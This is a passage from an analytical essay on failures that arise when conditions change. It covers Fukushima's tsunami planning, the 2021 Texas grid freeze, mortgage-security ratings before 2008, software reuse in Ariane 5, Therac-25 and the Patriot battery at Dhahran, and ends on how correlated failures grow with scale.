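Because the data cover only a few centuries, the missing record is weak evidence. The appeal to official opinion is stronger. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, a Cabinet Office body, considered a large earthquake off Fukushima and decided not to plan for one. But the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, also a government body, disagreed, and TEPCO acted on the expert view that suited it better. TEPCO had also drilled five boreholes along the coast and found deposits from the Jogan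 tsunami in the two to the north but not in the three to the south. That was a good reason to keep drilling, but it didn't justify leaving the switchboards unprotected in the meantime.

The committee found TEPCO's inaction "puzzling" because the company had responded to other warnings. It had raised pumps after the wave estimates of 2002 and 2009. After an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007, it added an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Daiichi and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors. Both proved useful in 2011. Yet when the estimated wave height nearly doubled, the committee wrote, TEPCO seemed to "lack a sense of urgency" and called for more studies. The civil engineers' review of the method was due to finish in 2012 and be published in 2013.

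The 2008 figures look more accurate in hindsight than they were. The trial calculation gave 15.7 metres of inundation, very close to the 15.5 metres of 2011, but it assumed a far smaller earthquake and its wave at the shore was about 3 metres too low, so the match seems to be partly luck. TEPCO had a plausible calculation that showed its main site under water, but not an accurate forecast.

That should have been enough to justify some cheap precautions. Even the tsunami in the milder Jogan result would have submerged the seawater pumps, which TEPCO had protected only up to about 6 metres. A new sea wall would have been a major project, but the committee also lists smaller steps, such as sealing the entrances to buildings, moving generators and switchgear higher, and keeping spare equipment uphill. It accepts that these steps might not have kept the water out in 2011, but thinks they might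 have reduced the damage and helped operators restore power sooner.

Another company, the owner of the Tokai Daini plant farther down the coast, did act on a smaller warning. In 2007 it found that one prefecture's new disaster plan implied a higher tsunami than it had allowed for, and it decided to build a higher wall around the plant's seawater pumps. In 2011 the tsunami there reached 5.4 metres and disabled one generator's pump, but the reactor shut down safely using the remaining generators.

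Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and now requires owners to upgrade existing plants when safety standards rise. Owners must also look further back in the geological record for active faults. Until 2006, the stricter of two earthquake standards counted a fault as active if it had moved in the past 50,000 years. Japan extended this period to about 120,000 to 130,000 years in 2006, and in 2013 to as much as 400,000 years where the geological evidence is unclear.

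### The Texas freeze

The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded the plant's design basis, but much of the equipment that froze in Texas ten years later should have been able to withstand the cold.

In February 2021, Arctic air spread over the south-central United States, and temperatures fell to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. These figures come from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

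Generating units failed partly because many southern power stations leave their boilers and turbines in the open so that they do not overheat in summer. This exposes pipes and instruments to hard frost, whereas northern stations usually keep such equipment indoors. Ice also formed on the blades of wind turbines. Across Texas and the neighbouring grids, 1,045 generating units failed, failed to start or had to cut their output. Of these units, 58% ran on gas and 27% were wind farms. Freezing directly caused 44% of the incidents. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell, caused another 21%.

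Fuel problems accounted for 31% of the incidents, and nearly all of them were gas shortages. Gas comes out of the ground with water, which can freeze in the equipment at the wellhead and stop the flow. Some producers also shut wells in advance to protect them. At its lowest, on 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Households also needed more gas for heating, and many power stations had contracts that did not guarantee delivery.

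The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Its operators have to keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment. When supply falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and if it stays too low, generators disconnect automatically. That makes the shortage worse and can bring down the whole grid. The only quick remedy left is load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers.

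ERCOT first ordered 1,000 MW of demand cut off at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW. Power stations kept failing. The frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before about 17,000 MW of generation would disconnect. It stayed below the critical level for more than four minutes, then recovered. By 7 p.m. ERCOT had cut off 20,000 MW, and the cuts went on for nearly three days. For more than two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was out of action, nearly half the highest winter demand Texas had ever recorded.

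The neighbouring grid to the north, the Southwest Power Pool, was short of about 20,000 MW of generation for four days, yet it never cut off more than 2,718 MW of demand because it could import electricity from eastern states that the cold had spared. ERCOT's grid is almost separate from the rest of the country and could import at most 1,220 MW.

### The loop between gas and electricity

Tight coupling spreads failures, and in Texas the gas and electricity systems depended on each other. Power stations need gas, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. Some of ERCOT's power cuts hit gas facilities that were supplying power stations. This reduced the gas supply, which could shut down more generation and force further cuts.

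An operator that sheds load therefore has to know which customers keep the power stations running. FERC and NERC recommended rules to exempt critical gas facilities from load shedding, and called for further study of how to identify them. They also wanted to stop these facilities from joining schemes in which customers agree to use less electricity in an emergency.

The loop can explain only part of the gas shortage, because the shortage began before the power cuts. Wells began to fail around 7 February, and a lack of gas was already disabling power stations that week. ERCOT did not shed load until 15 February, so load shedding can have worsened the shortage only from then on. The loop is an appealing explanation because a better list of customers would be a cheap fix, but even a perfect list would not have kept wells and power stations from freezing.

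### Was the freeze beyond the design basis?

On 15 February, temperatures in some places were 40 to 50°F (22 to 28°C) below the average low for that date. But FERC and NERC found that in 81% of the outages caused by freezing, the unit failed at a temperature above the minimum its owner said it could withstand. These units had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW. The 81% covers Texas and its neighbours together, so the share for Texas alone may differ.

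Wind and freezing rain cool equipment faster than still, dry air, and FERC and NERC recommended that owners allow for both. If a unit fails in a winter storm at a temperature above its rated minimum, the rating is a poor guide to what the unit can withstand. Unlike TEPCO, which had underestimated how often dangerous conditions would arise, many owners in Texas and nearby had failed to recognize some conditions as dangerous.

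The Texas freeze also had precedents. Cold had threatened the reliability of the US grid three times in the previous ten years, in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and the 2011 freeze had also forced load shedding in Texas. The 2021 freeze caused more than four times as much unplanned loss of generation as the 2011 freeze, but for similar reasons. Federal investigators had recommended winter precautions after 2011 and again after 2018, and regional bodies repeated the advice every year. In 2021, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no plan for cold weather.

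An owner who follows such advice spends money now to protect against a freeze that may not come for years. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2021 outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion, but the whole state bore that loss, not only the companies whose equipment froze. FERC and NERC recommended requiring owners to refit their units and allowing them to recover the cost.

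In August 2021 FERC approved a rule requiring every generating unit to have a cold-weather plan. The rule took effect in April 2023, after two more winters, and did not cover gas wells. The inquiry could only appeal to Congress, state legislatures and other regulators about the wells.

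## A lasting change in conditions: mortgage securities before 2008

The change that ruined American mortgage securities built up over years, while the cold in Texas lasted about a week. Lenders made increasingly risky loans as house prices rose, and then prices fell in much of the country at once. Banks and rating agencies had judged the securities by data from before the fall. Trading the securities had also helped push house prices up and lending standards down.

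### How risky loans became safe securities

A lender can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or sell it. In securitisation, a bank buys thousands of mortgages, pools them and sells investors claims on the payments. It ranks these claims, called tranches, so that the junior tranche takes the first losses and the senior tranche loses money only when the tranches below it have nothing left. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch then rate each tranche on the scale they use for company bonds. The highest rating is AAA, which investors treat as almost free of risk. BBB is the lowest band that counts as investment grade.

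Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the technique with three bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and issues three ranked claims. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim fails only when all three do, which happens 0.1% of the time. The middle claim fails 2.8% of the time and the junior claim 27.1%. Two of the three claims are therefore safer than any bond in the pool. The three figures still add up to 30%, so the total risk is the same, but the junior claim carries most of it.

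The safety of the senior claim depends on whether the loans tend to default together. Suppose a pool has five mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior claim loses money only if all five default. If they default independently, the chance of a loss is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million. If they always default together, it is 1 in 20, which is 160,000 times higher. The forecaster Nate Silver compared mortgage pools under these two assumptions in *The Signal and the Noise*, according to the finance blog Treasury Cafe (2014).

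Real loans fall in between. Suppose house prices rise in nine periods out of ten, and each loan then has a 2% chance of default. In one period out of ten, prices fall and the chance is 32%. The average chance of default is still 5%, and within each kind of period the loans default independently. Yet the chance that all five default is about 1 in 3,000, a thousand times higher than for independent loans, and nearly all of it comes from the periods of falling prices. The default correlation, which is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always default together, is only about 0.17.

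An analyst whose data came entirely from periods of rising prices would see a default rate of 2% and no correlation between defaults, and would estimate the senior tranche's risk at 1 in 312 million. Collecting more loans from the same years would not help, because even a million loans from one long boom provide only one observation of the housing market, however much they show about borrowers.

### Why the boom hid the correlation

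While prices rise, a borrower who falls ill or loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, or borrow more against it. Defaults then depend mostly on personal misfortunes, which happen to people at different times. When the house is worth less than the debt, selling it no longer repays the loan. A national fall in prices puts many borrowers in this position at the same time, much like a common-mode failure in engineering.

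Data were especially scarce for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor or short credit histories. Lenders made $96.8 billion of them in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when they made up 22% of new mortgages, according to Coval and colleagues. Most of the subprime market had therefore never been through a housing slump.

In March 2007, Fitch's analysts told investors on a conference call that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. An employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time. The analysts replied that the model would start to break down. If prices fell by 1% to 2% a year, they said, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's analysts could therefore identify the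 condition that would make their model fail, much as TEPCO had calculated a wave that would flood its plant.

The banks and agencies believed that sound loans in one region would offset losses in another, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter from the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever subprime and similar loans were common.

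### Pooling the leftovers

Banks had trouble selling the lower tranches of mortgage securities, so they pooled those too, into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided each CDO into new tranches. Rating agencies gave most of a typical CDO an AAA rating even though it consisted largely of tranches rated BBB or A. They reasoned that if one of these tranches went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

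Coval and colleagues simulated a second round of pooling, starting with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the default correlation within each pool was 0.20. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed any losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value, and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches in the same way. All of the new pool except the tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses qualified for AAA.

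These new AAA ratings were fragile. If the bonds' chance of default was really 7.5%, the middle tranche of the second round fell from AAA to BBB, even though the bonds themselves stayed in the BB band, just below investment grade. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff. It lost a quarter of its expected payoff if the correlation within pools rose from 0.20 to 0.60 and the chance of default stayed the same.

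The senior tranches of the first round held up much better. Doubling the bonds' chance of default to 10% lowered these tranches' rating to the A band but reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%. A single round of pooling could therefore produce securities that were wrongly rated but still paid nearly everything they had promised. The simulation probably understates the danger in the second round, because it assumes that defaults in different pools are independent, whereas a national fall in house prices would affect all 40 pools.

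By 2006, other securitised products made up the collateral for 55% of CDOs by value, up from 2.6% in 1998.

### What happened to the AAA ratings

In Fitch's records, company bonds rated AAA had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and Fitch used these records in its model for rating CDOs. According to figures in Heitfield (2017), S&P later downgraded $660 billion (27%) of the $2.5 trillion of American mortgage tranches from 2005 to 2007 that it had first rated AAA. The share was 35% with CDOs and some related products included. Agencies cut 27 of 30 tranches of Merrill Lynch's 2007 CDOs from AAA to junk (below investment grade).

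These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 0.19%, because a downgrade is a revised opinion about the chance of default, not a default. But bonds with a real default risk that low should hardly ever be downgraded to junk within a year or two, let alone nine-tenths of the bonds from one bank.

### Lenders who stopped looking

Default models also failed on individual mortgages, before anyone cut them into tranches. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that securitisation caused this by changing what lenders bothered to find out.

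A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to ask whether the borrower's job is secure and whether someone has inflated the valuation of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because the lender cannot prove it to an outsider. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the price of the house are hard information. Investors who buy the loan see only the hard information, so they pay the same for a reliable borrower as for an unreliable one with the same score. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore gains nothing by spending money to tell them apart. It may as well stop asking, and the group of borrowers with any given score then becomes less reliable.

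The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by the two pieces of hard information rose from about 3% to almost 50%. Lenders seem to have given less and less weight to other information.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model had predicted only about 6%. National house prices were still rising over those two years, so a fall in prices cannot explain the gap.

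For 2005 and 2006, they tried to separate the two causes. They refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then made a second version that also used the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, each version underpredicted defaults.

| Loans made in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
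|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

They concluded that about half the refitted model's error remains after accounting for house prices. That may overstate the lenders' role. The model's estimate of the effect of house prices came from years when prices were mostly rising, so its predictions of how borrowers would react to a fall were extrapolations. If borrowers reacted more sharply than predicted, the fall in prices caused some of the remaining error.

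Two further tests support the explanation. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for loans whose borrowers had documented little or nothing about their finances, where soft information matters most. These loans were concentrated in much the same postal areas as fully documented ones, so local house prices cannot easily explain the difference. The same method predicted defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation dominated the market, with an average error close to zero.

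The study can't rule out other changes that happened as securitisation grew as explanations for its findings. There is also evidence that default models failed on earlier mortgages, made when private firms securitised hardly any. But the loans of 2001 to 2004 show that conditions were getting worse while house prices still made the market look healthy.

Economists call this kind of failure a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a statistical relationship may break down once people change their behaviour. In the journal version of their paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) made the stronger claim that lenders had an incentive to make loans that scored well on the characteristics investors saw, even if other information pointed to a worse borrower, which is close to gaming a measure.

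The securities also affected house prices, whereas bets on a storm do not affect the storm. According to the FCIC, CDOs came to buy "virtually all" of the BBB mortgage tranches, which gave lenders money for more mortgages. Coval and colleagues note that cheap credit fed the housing bubble. Rising prices then kept defaults low, which gave investors little reason to doubt the ratings.

### Was it the shift, or was it fraud?

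The mathematician Cathy O'Neil thinks this account is too lenient on the industry. In a reply to Silver on her blog mathbabe, *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012), she argued that the agencies "did not accidentally have bad underlying models" and that the bankers did not really believe the securities were safe.

Good evidence supports her view. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and the three largest agencies doubled their annual revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One analyst complained in an email that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Senate investigators reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about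 lax lending and growing mortgage fraud. Both agencies issued public warnings as early as 2003 but kept issuing inflated ratings until July 2007.

Part of the error in CDO ratings cannot be blamed on missing data about house prices. Griffin and Tang compared the ratings with the output of an agency's own model. The agency had made adjustments outside the model, and the largest went to the CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA portion. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the notes rated AAA met only the agency's standard for AA. If the agency had followed its model and its own standards, the AAA notes would have averaged BBB and been worth 20.1% less.

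On the other hand, the firms that arranged CDOs kept more and more of the senior tranches, according to the FCIC, and Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS took some of the largest losses. A bank that knew it was selling bad securities would have tried to hold fewer of them. This is decent evidence against bank-wide fraud, but weaker evidence against fraud by individual employees, whose bonuses depended on the volume they sold and who did not have to repay them when the bank lost money years later.

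Issuers could also shop around for the most generous agency. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers did this. But two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of all tranches, which left less room for shopping. The paper considers overreliance on models that ignored economy-wide default correlation one of the main causes, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal.

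Bad incentives do not explain the timing of the crisis, because they were in place for years while the senior tranches kept paying. The FCIC treats the collapse of the housing market as the trigger, which is more plausible than the Senate investigators' explanation. They called the mass downgrades of July 2007 the "immediate trigger" of the crisis, as Banker & Tradesman's *Panel credit raters triggered financial crisis* reported, but those downgrades came months after the housing market had begun to collapse.

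None of this evidence shows how much of the losses came from dishonesty and how much from the change in conditions, so it does not establish that fraud caused most of them. Fitch's answers on the conference call show that the change could have been foreseen. If lenders and agencies had been honest, falling prices would have exposed far fewer bad loans and inflated ratings. But an honest agency that estimated correlation only from the boom years would still have rated many of the senior tranches too highly.

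## Components reused in a new setting

A reused component faces new conditions because someone moves it to a new setting, whereas Fitch's housing model faced them because the market changed. The component worked in its first setting partly because of some fact about that setting, such as how fast a rocket picks up speed or how long soldiers leave a radar switched on. Often nobody wrote this fact into the specification, because it was always true there. Engineers who reuse the component then know that it worked well before, but not that its success depended on this fact.

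### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket took off for the first time, from Kourou in French Guiana. It flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded about 4 km above the ground. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the cost at about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and a year's delay. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a piece of software reused from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need.

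The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that senses the rocket's movements and works out its speed and orientation. Before lift-off the unit aligns itself, using gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north. This calculation makes sense only while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let engineers restart it without a full realignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, which had a different launch sequence.

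One result of the calculation, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed safely below that limit for the 40 seconds of flight during which the calculation ran. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

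The programmers had searched the program for operations that might cause such an overflow and found seven variables at risk. But the project wanted the unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity, so they added code to catch an overflow for only four. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The inquiry found no mention of this reasoning in the source code. Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to it, but there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

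The overflow occurred in a useless calculation and need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error. The unit's designers were thinking of random hardware faults, where a shutdown makes sense because a backup unit can take over. On this flight the backup ran the same software, and the same overflow had stopped it about 0.05 seconds earlier.

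The main unit sent out a diagnostic pattern as it failed, and the flight computer read this pattern as flight data. It then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket, as designed.

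### The missing trajectory

Checking Ariane 5's planned trajectory against the 16-bit limit could have revealed the problem, but the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. Lions does not give their reason, but they probably thought of the unit as a finished product, because its design was practically the same as the one already flying on Ariane 4. The inquiry presumed that people had kept the alignment function running for a similar reason, because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

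The omission also affected testing, because the supplier tested the unit against its specification. The unit passed environmental tests that went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to require, but nobody ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have used a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation while feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight, since a laboratory cannot reproduce the acceleration itself. The inquiry concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. When engineers ran the software on the actual trajectory after the accident, it failed in the same way.

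The project also missed a chance to find the flaw when it simulated complete Ariane 5 flights on the ground. The simulation facility used many of the rocket's real components but replaced the two reference units with software models. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, because the facility could not generate precise enough signals for them and ran on a 6-millisecond cycle, while the units ran on a 1-millisecond cycle. Engineers also needed a model to simulate failures, and they considered the units already fully qualified.

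The inquiry accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it better to give up some precision and test the whole system together. A model is a poor substitute here because its builders will leave out any flaw they do not know about.

Le Lann objected to the inquiry's conclusion that the errors lay in the software. He argued that programmers cannot be expected to guess a specification, and that the real failure was in system engineering, the earlier work of establishing what the whole rocket requires of its parts. Better programmers would not have been enough to prevent the failure, because the same specification would still not have told them how quickly Ariane 5 accelerated. But the disagreement is smaller than he suggests, since the inquiry also criticised the specification and recommended adding trajectory data to it.

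### Therac-25

The Ariane 5 rocket reused software that relied on the way the older Ariane 4 flew. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reused software that relied on safety equipment the new machine lacked.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, put the machine on sale in late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced from the same beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, although only eleven of the machines were ever installed. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits and government records. (Leveson is the critic of Reason's model, and this Turner is Clark Turner, a computer scientist.)

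According to Leveson and Turner, a single programmer developed the Therac-25's software over several years. It grew out of the Therac-6 program and used routines from the Therac-20. Both older machines were versions of models that had worked without a computer, and they kept those models' hardware safety devices. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

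Two of the accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Each time, the operator entered X-ray treatment by mistake, noticed, moved the cursor back up and changed it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. The program was supposed to check for changes throughout that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first step. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable, which places equipment in the beam's path, to the position for electrons. Producing X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam, and this beam now hit the patient directly. Both patients died, and later simulations put the first patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

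After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist found the cause after the second accident by working through the operator's keystrokes with her. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault reliably. The fault became more likely as operators gained experience and edited faster, and a tester who typed slowly would never have seen it.

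Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the same fault on his centre's Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses since the centre acquired it, up to three times a week when a new class of students started and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students' unusual editing triggered the same software error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-20's clean safety record therefore depended on the circuits as well as the software. The blown fuses were evidence about the software, but until the accidents in Tyler they had seemed only a nuisance.

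AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failure occurred in that time, the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 900 hours.

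Besides reuse, Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering for the Therac-25 accidents, and they point out that AECL's practice of fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe. The trust in software that led AECL to drop the interlocks has persisted. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

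### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot air defence system depended on its crews using it as intended. The US Army originally designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. Crews were supposed to operate a battery for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel and faced Iraqi Scud missiles flying at about 3,750 mph.

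On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery failed to track the Scud, which hit an American barracks. No Patriot was fired at the Scud, and it killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed an error in the way the computer calculated time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the system uses a missile's speed and the time it was last detected to predict where it will be next. The system then looks for the missile only in an area around that point, called the range gate, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

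The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Written in binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimals. The computer cut it off after 24 binary digits, according to *The Patriot Missile Failure*. Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short, an error of roughly one part in a million. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was:

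3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

A missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time, which is the shift GAO reports. At 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, it would cover about 575 metres. The table shows GAO's figures. Its last column is extrapolated from a measurement in Israel, where the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of range gate | Shift as share of gate |
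|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

The system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The battery at Dhahran had passed that point about 80 hours before the attack.

GAO's explanation doesn't fully account for the failure, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to predict a missile's position. If both times are wrong by a third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. According to *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992), the program had a more accurate routine for converting time, but the programmers had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole error remained. If Skeel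 is right, an incomplete improvement created the flaw and the long deployment triggered it.

The Army had received the Israeli measurement on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. American commanders had no such data because they feared that attaching recorders might shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could have calculated the 20-hour limit with a single multiplication, but GAO found that Army officials never used the data to do so. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

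The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. Even that might not have saved the barracks, because Skeel notes there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

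### The case for reuse

Despite these accidents, there are good reasons to reuse components. A program's record in the field is evidence of how well it works, and anyone who rewrites the program gives up that evidence. Rewriting also brings new faults. The Ariane engineers who hesitated to alter working software had reason to, because even a small change can introduce a fault, as the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's clock suggests.

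Leveson and Turner consider it naive to assume that extensive past use makes software safer. They write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". They think that rewriting a whole program to give it a clean and simple design may often be safer.

That is good advice for a program like the Therac-25's, which had little documentation and whose author left the company in 1986. It would have helped less with Ariane 5, because the programmers of a new reference unit would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the rocket's trajectory, and could have made the same mistake. The inquiry recommended the much simpler step of switching off the alignment function after lift-off.

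### When a field record transfers

According to Le Lann, engineers can safely reuse a design if it was proved to solve a problem at least as demanding as the new one. He wanted mathematical proofs at every stage of design, though he acknowledged that methods for producing them had emerged only recently.

The software-testing model gives a less strict version. If no condition is more than ten times as common in the new setting as in the old one, each term in the sum for the chance of failure can grow at most tenfold, and so can the total. A record that supports a failure rate below one in 10,000 in the old setting would then support a rate below one in 1,000 in the new one.

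On Ariane 4, however, the horizontal bias never came near the 16-bit limit while the alignment function was running. The calculation cannot adjust for a condition that never occurred, so even a thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about what happened on Ariane 5. The calculation also requires people to know how common each condition is in both settings, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI model because it has so many uses.

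The calculation also assumes that the same conditions cause harm in both settings. A quick correction at the keyboard could blow a fuse on the Therac-20, but it could kill the patient on the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's interlocks. Removing them enlarged *F*, the set of conditions in which the system fails, even if operators typed exactly as before. Before relying on a component's field record, engineers need to check what the rest of the old system did when the component went wrong.

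### Declaring a component's limits

To make such checks possible, Lions wanted every mission-critical device to have a mandatory "declaration of limitation" listing the restrictions on use that result from how it was built. For the reference unit, the declaration could have stated in one line that the horizontal bias must fit into 16 bits while the alignment function runs. The inquiry also recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and check them against these restrictions. It wanted documents that justify design decisions to get as much attention as the code.

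The European Space Agency accepted all the recommendations. According to its *Ariane 501* (1996), it also planned for equipment engineers to report how their units behave, including when they fail, and for system engineers to tell them how the rocket would use the units in flight. Both are necessary because a declared limit can only help prevent a failure if someone compares it with the new setting.

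People can declare only the limits they know about. The Ariane programmers knew they had left three variables unprotected and could have declared this, even though nobody had fully analysed how large the horizontal bias might become after lift-off. AECL could not have warned of an eight-second fault it had not found, but it could have recorded that its older software had treated patients only on machines with hardware interlocks. That would have given engineers a reason to test the software without interlocks.

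A declaration also has to be specific enough to act on. On 21 February the Army told Patriot crews that there was a limit on running time, but not that it was 20 hours, so a crew that had been running its battery for four days could not tell from the message that it had passed the limit.

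## Scale and tighter connections between parts

A flaw can also surface when a component stays where it is but people use more copies of it or connect it to more things. This growth gives rare failures more chances to occur. That is its easiest effect to manage, because an owner can plan for more breakdowns with spare machines and repair crews.

The plan works only if the breakdowns come a few at a time. A shared flaw can make many copies fail at once, and close connections can spread a disturbance before anyone has time to step in.

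### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose each of *N* devices has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. Count a failure as 1 and a working device as 0. The variance of one device's count, its average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). If any two devices have a correlation of *r*, each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further *rp*(1 − *p*). The number of devices that fail therefore has this variance:

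variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With 10,000 devices and *p* = 0.001, an average of 10 fail per day regardless of the correlation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the daily number typically differs from 10.

| Correlation between devices | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 4.5 |
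| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

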